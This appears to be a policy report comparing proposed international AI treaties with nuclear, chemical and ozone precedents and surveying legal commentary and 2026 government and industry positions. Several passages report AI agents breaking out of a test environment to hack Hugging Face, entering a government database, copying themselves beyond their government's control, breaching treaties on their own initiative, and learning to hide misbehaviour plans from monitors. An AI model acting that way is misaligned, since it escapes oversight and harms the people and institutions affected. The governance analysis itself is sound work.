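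MIRI halved the convention's ten-day deadline for answering another country's suspicions because digital developments spread quickly. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that even five days may be too long. The shorter deadline helps less than it seems to, because a cheat could still finish a banned run in time by using twice as many chips. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, about 1,170 H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days, and about 2,340 could do it in five.

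MIRI also left out the convention's standard for an adequate answer. The convention requires a country to supply enough information to resolve the concern and to explain how the information resolves it. The MIRI agreement requires only "clarification", so Chile could reply that its suspicious building was a warehouse and say nothing more. Under the convention, an unsatisfied accuser can take part in a special session of the council and, after 60 days, ask for a special session of all the parties. Under the MIRI agreement, it can only appeal to the American–Chinese council.

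The commentary also wrongly says that the council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". The Non-Proliferation Treaty creates no such board. Its rules on amendments mention the Board of Governors of the IAEA, a separate organisation. The IAEA's board has 35 members and usually decides by majority, so it is also a poor model for a council of two members with vetoes.

Much of the wording on institutions in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues matches Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the accompanying note does not credit it. Both texts provide for "a forum for consultation and cooperation" and a Director-General who is "head and chief administrative officer", with the same renewable four-year term. The draft omits the convention's highest body, a conference of all parties that elects a 41-member council and appoints the Director-General.

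They also left out a useful compromise on membership, which as a rule gives 16 of the 41 council seats to countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. An AI council could likewise reserve seats for countries important to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, without giving them a veto.

Under the convention, the conference has the power to recommend sanctions to member states. The commentary also wrongly assigns this power to the Executive Council, which can advise the conference and take grave, urgent cases directly to the United Nations. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could call for sanctions without consulting the other parties.

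### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two of its mechanisms would suit an AI treaty well, but none of the AI drafts clearly borrows either.

Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* restricts trade with non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals and some products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing both suppliers and customers. The parties can exempt a non-party that shows it meets the treaty's limits.

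The other mechanism, called an adjustment, lets the parties tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. The new limits apply to all parties without another round of ratification. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties agreed on faster cuts. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes these adjustments as "binding on all Parties" from the following September. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The WTO notes that the protocol had to be flexible enough to keep up with new scientific evidence. According to the OECD, later changes added chemicals and sped up the phase-outs.

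Scher and colleagues cite the protocol only as an example of a treaty implemented through domestic law, because the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry it out. Their agreement still has rough equivalents of both mechanisms, as do some other drafts.

| Text | Trade with outsiders | Changes without new ratification |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Presumption against selling them AI chips | American–Chinese council can change the limits for everyone |
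| MIRI online draft | Only parties may have AI chips | Council of fifteen can change the limits for everyone |
| Compute-cap treaty | No limits on chip sales | Yearly review, with no voting rule |
| CIGI proposal | Nothing in its sample clauses | Council sets the risk tiers |
| Forethought draft | AI trade only for outsiders in good standing | Project can change its own threshold |

The Forethought draft comes closest to the protocol's trade rule, because non-parties that respect its training limit can keep trading. The MIRI agreement would let officials approve an exception, but it does not specify how a non-party could qualify. A clear test might persuade some countries to obey the limits even if they refuse to join.

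All parties to the Montreal Protocol can take part in decisions on adjustments, while the MIRI agreement leaves such decisions to two governments. The compute-cap treaty could use the Protocol's mechanism with few changes. Its parties already meet every year, so one more paragraph could let them lower the cap by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them.

### Where the analogies fail

The older treaties mostly control things that are easier to find than AI chips or models. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. INF Treaty inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile factory, but only those big enough to carry a missile. A smuggler could carry several H100 chips in a suitcase. Chip factories are more like nuclear plants because they are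 large, rare and difficult to build. But a trained model is a set of files, and none of these treaties controls something that people can copy at almost no cost.

AI's benefits are also harder to separate from its dangers. Most power reactors use much less enriched uranium than bombs do, so inspectors can allow one and forbid the other. Manufacturers found substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, so people could keep their refrigerators. A more capable general-purpose model has no obvious substitute, because the abilities that make it useful to a hospital may also help it do AI research.

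The missile treaties are less relevant to privately owned AI, since they limited weapons that governments owned. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide because it also covers companies. Each party must make the banned activities a crime on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. The MIRI agreement requires penalties for "domestic researchers", which might not cover a French scientist who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue banned work. Negotiators should copy the convention's rule on citizens abroad.

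Scher and colleagues also note that each American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without inspectors on site. These examples show that private companies can work under constant supervision by their own government. They are weaker evidence that companies would let American and Chinese inspectors examine their training code and data.

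None of the source treaties had to keep up with a technology changing as fast as AI. The OPCW text incorporates three technical changes made since the convention took effect in 1997, and only the one in 2020 altered the lists of chemicals. The Copenhagen adjustments were much faster but still took ten months to enter into force. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, the same amount of computation would achieve about 2.5 times as much training (3^(10/12)) by the end of a ten-month delay.

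The chemical convention has a quicker route than a full amendment. If its council recommends a technical change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the matter goes to the conference. Unlike the amendment rule in MIRI's online draft, this procedure lets one country delay a change but not necessarily block it.

The largest difference between a nuclear treaty and an AI treaty may be how much failure each can tolerate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues say it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. A nuclear treaty can be worthwhile despite four such failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one failure of an AI treaty could kill everyone.

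The MIRI agreement goes further than the nuclear treaty in several places, often with weaker precedents. For example, the main precedents it cites for its research ban are American secrecy and export laws and the voluntary guidelines that biologists adopted after a conference in 1975.

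## What legal scholars have said

Lawyers are well placed to judge whether clauses borrowed from older treaties would work for AI. Most who have written about an AI treaty discuss whether states need one and what kind. Few appear to have reviewed the wording of a particular draft.

### The wording of the bans

The nearest thing to such a review is a lawyer's online post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. It criticises proposals that define the banned AI by what it might cause, such as human extinction, because officials have to step in before that harm occurs and so need a definition based on something they can observe earlier. The post recommends sharp thresholds and strict liability, under which anyone who crosses a threshold is liable whatever they intended. Product safety law and export controls already penalise people for creating a risky situation,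 and the post attributes the success of nuclear treaties to bans on concrete precursors.

Most of this criticism would not undermine the MIRI agreement. The agreement defines superintelligence by an outcome, but its presumption about unauthorised training works much like strict liability. The compute-cap treaty's separate ban on human-level AI would be more vulnerable, because no threshold backs it up.

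Sharp numerical thresholds also have a drawback, because a developer knows exactly how to stay just below them. A broad ban can cover conduct that a threshold misses, so a drafter has good reason to include both and to attach the heaviest penalties to breaches of the threshold.

Some scholars have helped drafters informally. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which proposed the conditional treaty, thanks Villalobos and Maas in its acknowledgements for their insights.

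### Do states need a new treaty?

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. Harold Hongju Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department.

Such efforts can begin without a treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which publishes statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, including those against health care and elections. More than 100 leading specialists signed each statement. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh said the group acted because other efforts to develop such norms had stalled. The group plans to address AI too. Its statements are not binding, but experts can complete them without waiting for governments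 to agree.

The main reply to calls for a new treaty is that much of the law already exists. An analysis on Just Security points out that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology. The International Court of Justice, for example, has affirmed that the laws of war apply to every kind of weapon. States also have a duty of due diligence to protect other states from harm. If AI agents run by a French company damaged Belgium's power grid after France had ignored clear warnings, Belgium might have a legal claim under existing law.

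No existing rule limits how much computation France may allow or gives foreign inspectors access to a French data centre. The argument that existing law already covers AI is therefore a bigger problem for general clauses than for numerical caps. For example, CIGI's first sample obligation, which would forbid states to allow dangerously unsafe AI under their control, partly restates the existing duty of due diligence.

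*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, questions whether treaties can regulate something as widespread as AI. It draws on rational institutional design, a theory that countries shape institutions to fit the problem they face. Countries that only need a common standard, such as agreed radio frequencies, have little reason to cheat, but an agreement needs inspections and penalties when each country would gain by cheating.

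The essay recommends narrow agreements on separate problems, because governments are more likely to reach agreement when they negotiate fewer issues at once. It suggests starting with armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons.

This theory can be used to test the drafts. If American and Chinese leaders both believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, neither would gain by cheating, and each would mainly need reassurance that the other shared the belief. If they thought that whoever built it first would dominate the other, cheating would be tempting and they would need intrusive inspections. MIRI's preamble describes the first situation, but many of its inspection rules make more sense in the second. Governments would probably disagree about which situation they were in, so removing those rules would be risky.

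The essay's advice to favor narrow agreements is harder to follow for general-purpose AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop a company from training a model that later helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped human control. A cap on training runs is already fairly narrow, since it concerns a countable quantity and few companies. The essay's argument is therefore a stronger objection to CIGI's plan, which has nine possible protocols, than to the compute-cap treaty.

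### An agency before a treaty

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both worked with the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. They wrote it in July, days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led forum without mentioning the UN.

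The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would collect evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and help governments train regulators. It would also give countries a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall argue that AI is moving too fast to wait for every country to agree, so the agency "need not begin as a universal treaty body". Committed states such as Britain, India and Japan could start it together with scientists, civil society groups and responsible companies. The agency would need the United States and China in the long run, but it could start without them.

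Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization needs to be backed by a treaty, because expert bodies can recommend rules but cannot compel anyone to follow them. Huang accepts that treaties are slow, noting that the IAEA's founding statute took many years to conclude, and proposes a framework convention whose obligations expand through later protocols.

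Huang takes parts of the design from existing organisations.

| Existing body | What it does | Possible use in the AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | States that depart from its standards must notify it | Common methods for testing models |
| International Labour Organization | Employers and workers vote alongside governments | Seats for developers and affected communities |
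| CERN | Members pay according to national income, with a review every three years | MAGIC, which does not specify its members' shares |
| International Space Station | Each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own section | Forethought's data centres in several countries |

The last column is a suggestion for drafters, not part of Huang's plan. The aviation rule would not work for a cap on training. An airline can fly safely into a country that has announced unusual rules, but announcing a project to build superintelligence does not make the project safe.

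Huang would limit the organisation to civil AI and leave military uses to separate treaties, whereas the Davis essay would address military uses first. Huang's limit would make it easier for governments to join, but a country could avoid the rules by moving its largest training runs to a defence laboratory. The compute-cap treaty covers both civil and military AI, and this loophole is a good reason to do so.

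An agency without the United States or China could start work sooner, but it could not limit the companies that build the most powerful models. It would be most useful to the drafts that lack institutions. Its trained staff and tested standards could save the parties to the compute-cap treaty years of negotiation. The agency could also become the hub for the conditional treaty's network of safety institutes, although governments would have to give it the power to order a pause.

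Chesterman and Hall propose an agency that would start with broad support but little power, whereas the MIRI agreement starts with the two leading powers and gives other countries little say.

### Is the obstacle China or the companies?

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies. Industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index counted in 2022. He describes government lawyers who try to apply existing laws as "hopelessly outgunned" by technology companies' lawyers. He also cites a UN finding that seven wealthy countries had joined all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

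Both complete drafts bind states and rely on them to control companies. If Chesterman is right, some governments may sign in good faith and then fail to enforce the rules at home. The drafts partly address this problem, since even a very powerful company needs chips and electricity, and a government can cut off both. It is less clear whether a government would do this to a company that its economy and army depend on.

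The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more optimistic about supervising companies. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The conditional treaty depends on this being true, as does the lower level of the compute-cap treaty, where developers must show that they follow safeguards.

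An audit can show that a company followed the required process without showing that its model is safe. Even an honest company could pass every audit and then release a system with a dangerous ability that the tests had missed.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, argues that the United States cannot keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and also expect China to agree to slow down. China has few chips, so its best chance of catching up is to find better algorithms, perhaps by using AI to do the research. A ban on automated AI research would take away that chance and leave the American advantage in chips intact, so China would be better off with no deal.

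The commentary therefore proposes a trade in which China accepts the ban and gets access to the world's chips on equal terms with the United States. It compares this to the Cold War arms agreements that gave each side roughly equal numbers of weapons. It argues against the United States lifting the restrictions before a deal, because they are useful in bargaining.

The obvious objection is that the agreement might collapse after China buys the chips, leaving the United States with a much stronger rival. The MIRI agreement's exit terms are meant to address this, but China could refuse to give up its chips.

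The MIRI agreement includes part of the proposed trade, because it presumes that chip sales between parties are acceptable. But no article requires the United States to permit them, so American export law could still block every sale. If LawAI is right, Chinese negotiators would probably insist on such an article. The Forethought draft has a more basic problem, since it would formalise the American lead that LawAI thinks China would never accept.

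### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on LawAI's website, proposes that governments use AI agents designed to obey them but refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as planning military supplies or analysing intelligence, with little supervision.

The article first describes the risks of AI agents that lack such a design. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it to a newspaper or worry about prosecution, but an agent built only to be loyal would do none of these things. The article cites experiments in which people cheated more when they could delegate a task to an AI agent, and agents complied with dishonest requests far more often than human helpers did. An agent might also break a treaty without being told to, because it calculated that its government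 would benefit. Other countries could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation and might assume that the government had.

Suppose an American government laboratory has joined its systems to the MIRI agreement in this way, and an official asks an agent for a much cheaper method of training general-purpose models. The agent would reason roughly as follows:

1. It looks for rules that the task might breach and finds Article VIII, on restricted research.
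2. It works out what the unclear terms could mean, such as how much cheaper a method must be to count.
3. If the text does not settle the matter, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates the chance of a breach and compares it with the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

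Negotiators would have to set the accepted risk of a breach very low. If it were 1%, and a country's agents made 10,000 decisions that each carried that risk, they would breach the treaty about 100 times on average.

A treaty for such agents could look much like any other, but it would need some unusual clauses.

| Clause | Purpose | Closest provision in the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| List of the agents or model families covered | Stops an agent from concluding that the treaty does not apply to it | MIRI agreement registers chip clusters, not agents |
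| Agents' actions count as the state's own | Makes the state responsible for breaches | Parties must stop banned work in their jurisdiction |
| Clear statement of the treaty's purpose | Guides agents where the wording is unclear | Preambles of the compute-cap treaty and MIRI agreement |
| Accepted level of legal risk | Tells agents when to refuse | None |
| Named body to settle questions of meaning | Keeps different countries' agents from reading the text differently | MIRI agreement's Executive Council |
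| Publication of the agents' basic instructions | Lets other parties check for bias | None |

The text could also be far longer than a normal treaty, because agents can search thousands of pages in seconds. It could contain separate rules for individual military bases or data centres, and rules that apply only if a particular technology appears. But human negotiators would still have to agree on all of it, and they would have more to argue about in a longer text.

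The clause on responsibility addresses a point on which current law is unclear. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of people who act under its instructions or effective control. The UN's International Law Commission has written that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", and some lawyers conclude that an autonomous system cannot act for a state. The article replies that people still deploy and instruct these agents, and that a government controls an agent because it can switch it off. That argument would be weakest in the worst case, in which an agent had copied itself to computers its government did not control. A treaty clause could settle in advance whether the state is responsible.

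Another objection is that the law binds persons, and an AI agent is not a person. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AI to follow the law to telling cows to follow it. *Treaty-Following AI* avoids this problem by treating the treaty as a technical limit on what the agent will do. The state would remain the only party with legal duties.

Knowing whether an agent really follows the treaty is harder. Models often write out their reasoning, but this may not match how they reached their answer. In tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify unwritten international law but then did not use that method. Researchers have also found that penalising a model for openly planning to misbehave can teach it to hide the plan. *Large Language Models and International Law* adds that states might try to fill training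 data with their own legal views so that models repeat them.

AI has become good at legal argument. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in a leading international law competition for students. The judges gave them average to superior marks, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Current models are probably better. Greater legal skill makes AI agents that follow treaties more practical, but it also means they can write more convincing excuses for breaking the rules.

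The article suggests that treaty parties could test each other's agents until they were satisfied with the answers, without needing to understand how the agents reached them. It also predicts that the system would need fewer intrusive inspections. This seems too hopeful, because a government could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and run an unrestricted one in another building. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips were and what was running on them.

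Treaty-following agents could help with one of the MIRI agreement's weakest points, which is that permitted AI systems might be used for banned research. An agent that refused such work would enforce Article VIII inside the laboratory. But the paper mainly concerns agents used by governments, while private companies build the leading models. Drafters would have to add a requirement that companies use treaty-following agents too. Even then, anyone who had downloaded an open model could retrain it to ignore the treaty.

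Nor could the idea replace a cap on training. Making an agent obey a treaty reliably is itself an unsolved alignment problem.

Using AI agents to enforce promises might work better when the promise is to share money. If agents managed the accounts of Forethought's joint project, the members could design them to refuse to pay investors until Malawi had received its share. The United States could still replace those agents with more obedient ones, so Malawi would need a rule that no member could change the agents alone.

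## How governments, legislators and companies have responded

No official or legislator appears to have put the wording of any of these drafts before a parliament or a negotiating conference, but interest in controlling AI has grown quickly. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

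Recent incidents gave them specific reasons to worry. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Most of those who want international action have asked for testing, common standards or a new institution, and few have mentioned a treaty.

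| Government or company | What it wants | Position on a treaty limiting AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Talks and an incident channel with China | Opposed to any global scheme |
| China | A world AI cooperation organisation | Not opposed to oversight within the UN |
| European Union | Mandatory testing and possibly a new institution | No call for one, though it has ratified a treaty on AI and human rights |
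| United Kingdom | A G20 deal on human control in 2027 | Legal form left open |
| Barbados | Human control, and a say for small states | Form left open |
| OpenAI | Limits agreed among AI companies | Voluntary coordination |
| Anthropic | Common tests and a few narrow bans | Support for narrow agreements between states |
| Hugging Face | Disclosure of incidents and more open-source AI | No call for one |

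### Why the United States refuses

President Trump told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. The next day, 23 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to constrain it with a new global structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that the White House is also wary of any measure that could cause American companies to lose ground to their Asian rivals.

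The fear of falling behind China is a good argument against a limit that binds only American companies, but a weaker one against a treaty that binds Chinese companies equally, provided that inspectors could catch China cheating. It is reasonable to doubt that they could, because small chip clusters are hard to find.

The objection to global governance applies less to the MIRI agreement than to MIRI's earlier online draft, because the agreement gives the United States a veto. But the United States would still have to stop its companies from training more powerful models, and Kratsios ruled out even a pause.

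### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after Kratsios spoke, the White House announced that, at a summit in Washington, the US and China had set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought such steps could stop problems from escalating.

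This is voluntary coordination, since neither country accepted a limit on what it may build. But it resembles the leaders' hotline in the compute-cap treaty and would fit the early stages of MIRI's plan.

The two governments described the agreement in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one that refers to an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence". The difference is harmless in a summit statement but would matter a great deal in a treaty. Article I of the MIRI agreement would ban all AI if "superintelligence" were read in Trump's sense, so the definitions in Article II would have to settle the meaning in both languages.

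### What China has proposed

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested putting its headquarters there. Li warned that AI could end up limited to a few countries and companies. That is an argument for spreading the technology, whereas the MIRI agreement and the compute-cap treaty are mainly meant to restrain it. The organisation could eventually help to monitor a treaty, but American officials would probably not trust inspectors based in Shanghai.

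China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against a "clique" that forces others to take sides, and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

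Both of Fu's demands would create problems for the drafts. The MIRI agreement includes a presumption against selling AI chips to countries outside it. If the United States proposed the agreement, China might say this forces those countries to take sides. Under the usual way of counting operations, the compute-cap treaty would ban possession of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known Chinese open models. But China has more to gain from the MIRI agreement than Fu's speech suggests, because it would get the same veto as the United States and a presumption in favour of chip sales between members.

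### Europe's search for an institution

The September call that Finland and Norway organised is the nearest thing to a shared position among governments that want international controls. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed it, as did the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The list of signatories that Finland's president published at the launch did not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

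The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The draft treaties also use thresholds, but the consequences of crossing them are much stricter. The MIRI agreement would require a company that crossed a threshold to stop training, whereas the September call would only bring states together to meet. The leaders did not propose a number for any threshold, and agreeing to explore an institution would not oblige states to create one.

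France called the Security Council meeting, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and said the international community must now regulate it. President Macron said in a message quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) that by late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed France's Paris Call for AI Security.

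Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a country's market. This could work without the Trump administration's consent, because American companies would have to comply to sell in Europe. It would not reach a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal use.

### Britain's compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke at the General Assembly a few hours after Trump. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI, pointing to its ties with the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants a deal that year.

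UK Prime Minister Burnham's government calls the proposed deal the Manchester Compact. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists its main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

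Britain's AI Security Institute has given Burnham a reason to hurry. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, no developer of such systems may be able to promise with certainty that humans will stay in control. A treaty would have to specify what a company must do when it cannot show that it has control. The compute-cap treaty would keep its ban in place in that case, but the outline of the compact does not specify what would happen.

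The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. So Burnham will probably have to choose between a mild text that Trump accepts and a stronger one without him.

### The UN dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It was a forum for discussion, not for negotiating a treaty. Its main achievement may have been its attendance, since UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. These countries would have to be persuaded to join any treaty that aims for worldwide membership, and most of the private drafts were written without them.

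In November, Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to apply the rules. He did not specify whether the framework would be binding, and none of the elements he listed would limit training. Guterres wants the framework finished within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue that goal.

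Mottley said that small states often have no chance to influence rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale".

A country as small as Barbados has little power to demand such terms alone, so it would be sensible to include them in a treaty. None of the drafts contains anything close to them. Forethought's essay proposes kill switches, but only for the nine founding countries of its joint project. Mottley's switch would also be of limited use against the attack on the bank, because an agent running in another country would not need access from Barbados. The right to compensation might help more in that case.

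Participants at the summit urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. These pools would fit well with the MIRI agreement, which requires owners of small clusters to move them into shared, monitored facilities. The agreement has no provision to pay for the pools, but a drafter could add one to attract votes from the Caribbean or Africa.

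### Bills in Washington and Westminster

US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

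Both proposals are for national bans, and neither could create an international agreement. In both countries the government negotiates treaties. A legislature can urge it to start talks and can pass the domestic law that a treaty requires, but it cannot commit other countries. Trump would presumably veto the Sanders bill. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

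The Sanders bill is stricter than the MIRI agreement in one respect, because its ban is meant to be permanent. A later Congress could still repeal the ban.

A national ban would still help treaty negotiators. American diplomats would be more convincing if their own companies were already under the rule, and Miotti recommends passing the national ban before the treaty. However, rivals could continue the banned work in the meantime.

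More than 30 Canadian lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign to prohibit superintelligence. The campaign is not a bill and does not oblige the Canadian government to negotiate. Supporting it also does not imply that the lawmakers approve of the compute-cap treaty that Miotti helped to write. Prime Minister Mark Carney has committed himself to less by signing the Finnish and Norwegian call, which would explore an institution and let companies build superintelligence if they passed the tests.

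### What technology executives asked for

On 2 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a "simple framework" for advanced AI in the *Financial Times*. Chesterman and Hall describe it as an American-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Such a forum would rely on voluntary coordination. An American government that rejects global bodies might accept it, but Fu would probably call it a clique.

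Altman took a broader approach at the Security Council in September, where he appeared with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their requests.

Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found software weaknesses. He also said that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the compute-cap treaty does. But Altman did not say who would judge the evidence, and a company that judges its own has an interest in the result.

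Amodei came closest to endorsing a treaty. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify such commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

Amodei's example is easy to support partly because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means. It has no inspection system, so the verification he wants would be the more valuable part of his proposal. A ban on one use would also leave companies, including Anthropic, free to build models of any size.

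Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, disagreed with parts of the case for control. He thought the biggest risk was an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could frighten people into bad decisions. He wanted more open-source AI and compulsory sharing of the full record of what an agent did in an incident.

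His worry about concentrated power is a serious objection to joint projects such as MAGIC and Forethought's, but it is harder to reconcile with the danger of losing control. If a model can escape its developers, giving copies to thousands of people means thousands more developers have to contain it.

### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its own future.

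The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with whether it could reliably monitor what its model was doing. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that the post gives no figure for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement, and does not mention governments. A few hours earlier, Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation to pace frontier AI, and said that Anthropic would delay its next round of pre-training by at least six weeks.

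OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in small pieces called tokens. If a model gives the correct tokens of a passage a combined probability of *P*, and the passage has *N* tokens, then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ *P*)^(1/*N*)

A model that gave each correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, so a treaty based on this measure would forbid models that score below some number.

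A limit on perplexity applies to the result of training, so unlike a cap on computation, it would not weaken as training methods improved. Developers can also check a model's perplexity during training and stop before it reaches the limit.

The measure has serious faults too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed it, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that they divide text differently. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 25:

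2^(40/20) = 4 and 2^(40/25) ≈ 3.0

The second model looks better even though it predicted the passage no better. Negotiators could fix this by counting characters instead of tokens, and by having inspectors choose a passage and keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

Pachocki's other concession, which is harder to deal with, is that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers. A model could stay within the limit and still become much more capable if its owner gave it more time to reason. The training caps in the MIRI agreement have the same weakness.

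OpenAI has begun publishing its scores, but it calculates them from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Altman and Brockman say shared standards are needed so that careful companies do not fall behind reckless ones. That is a good argument for binding rules, because reckless companies could decline to join a voluntary agreement among laboratories.
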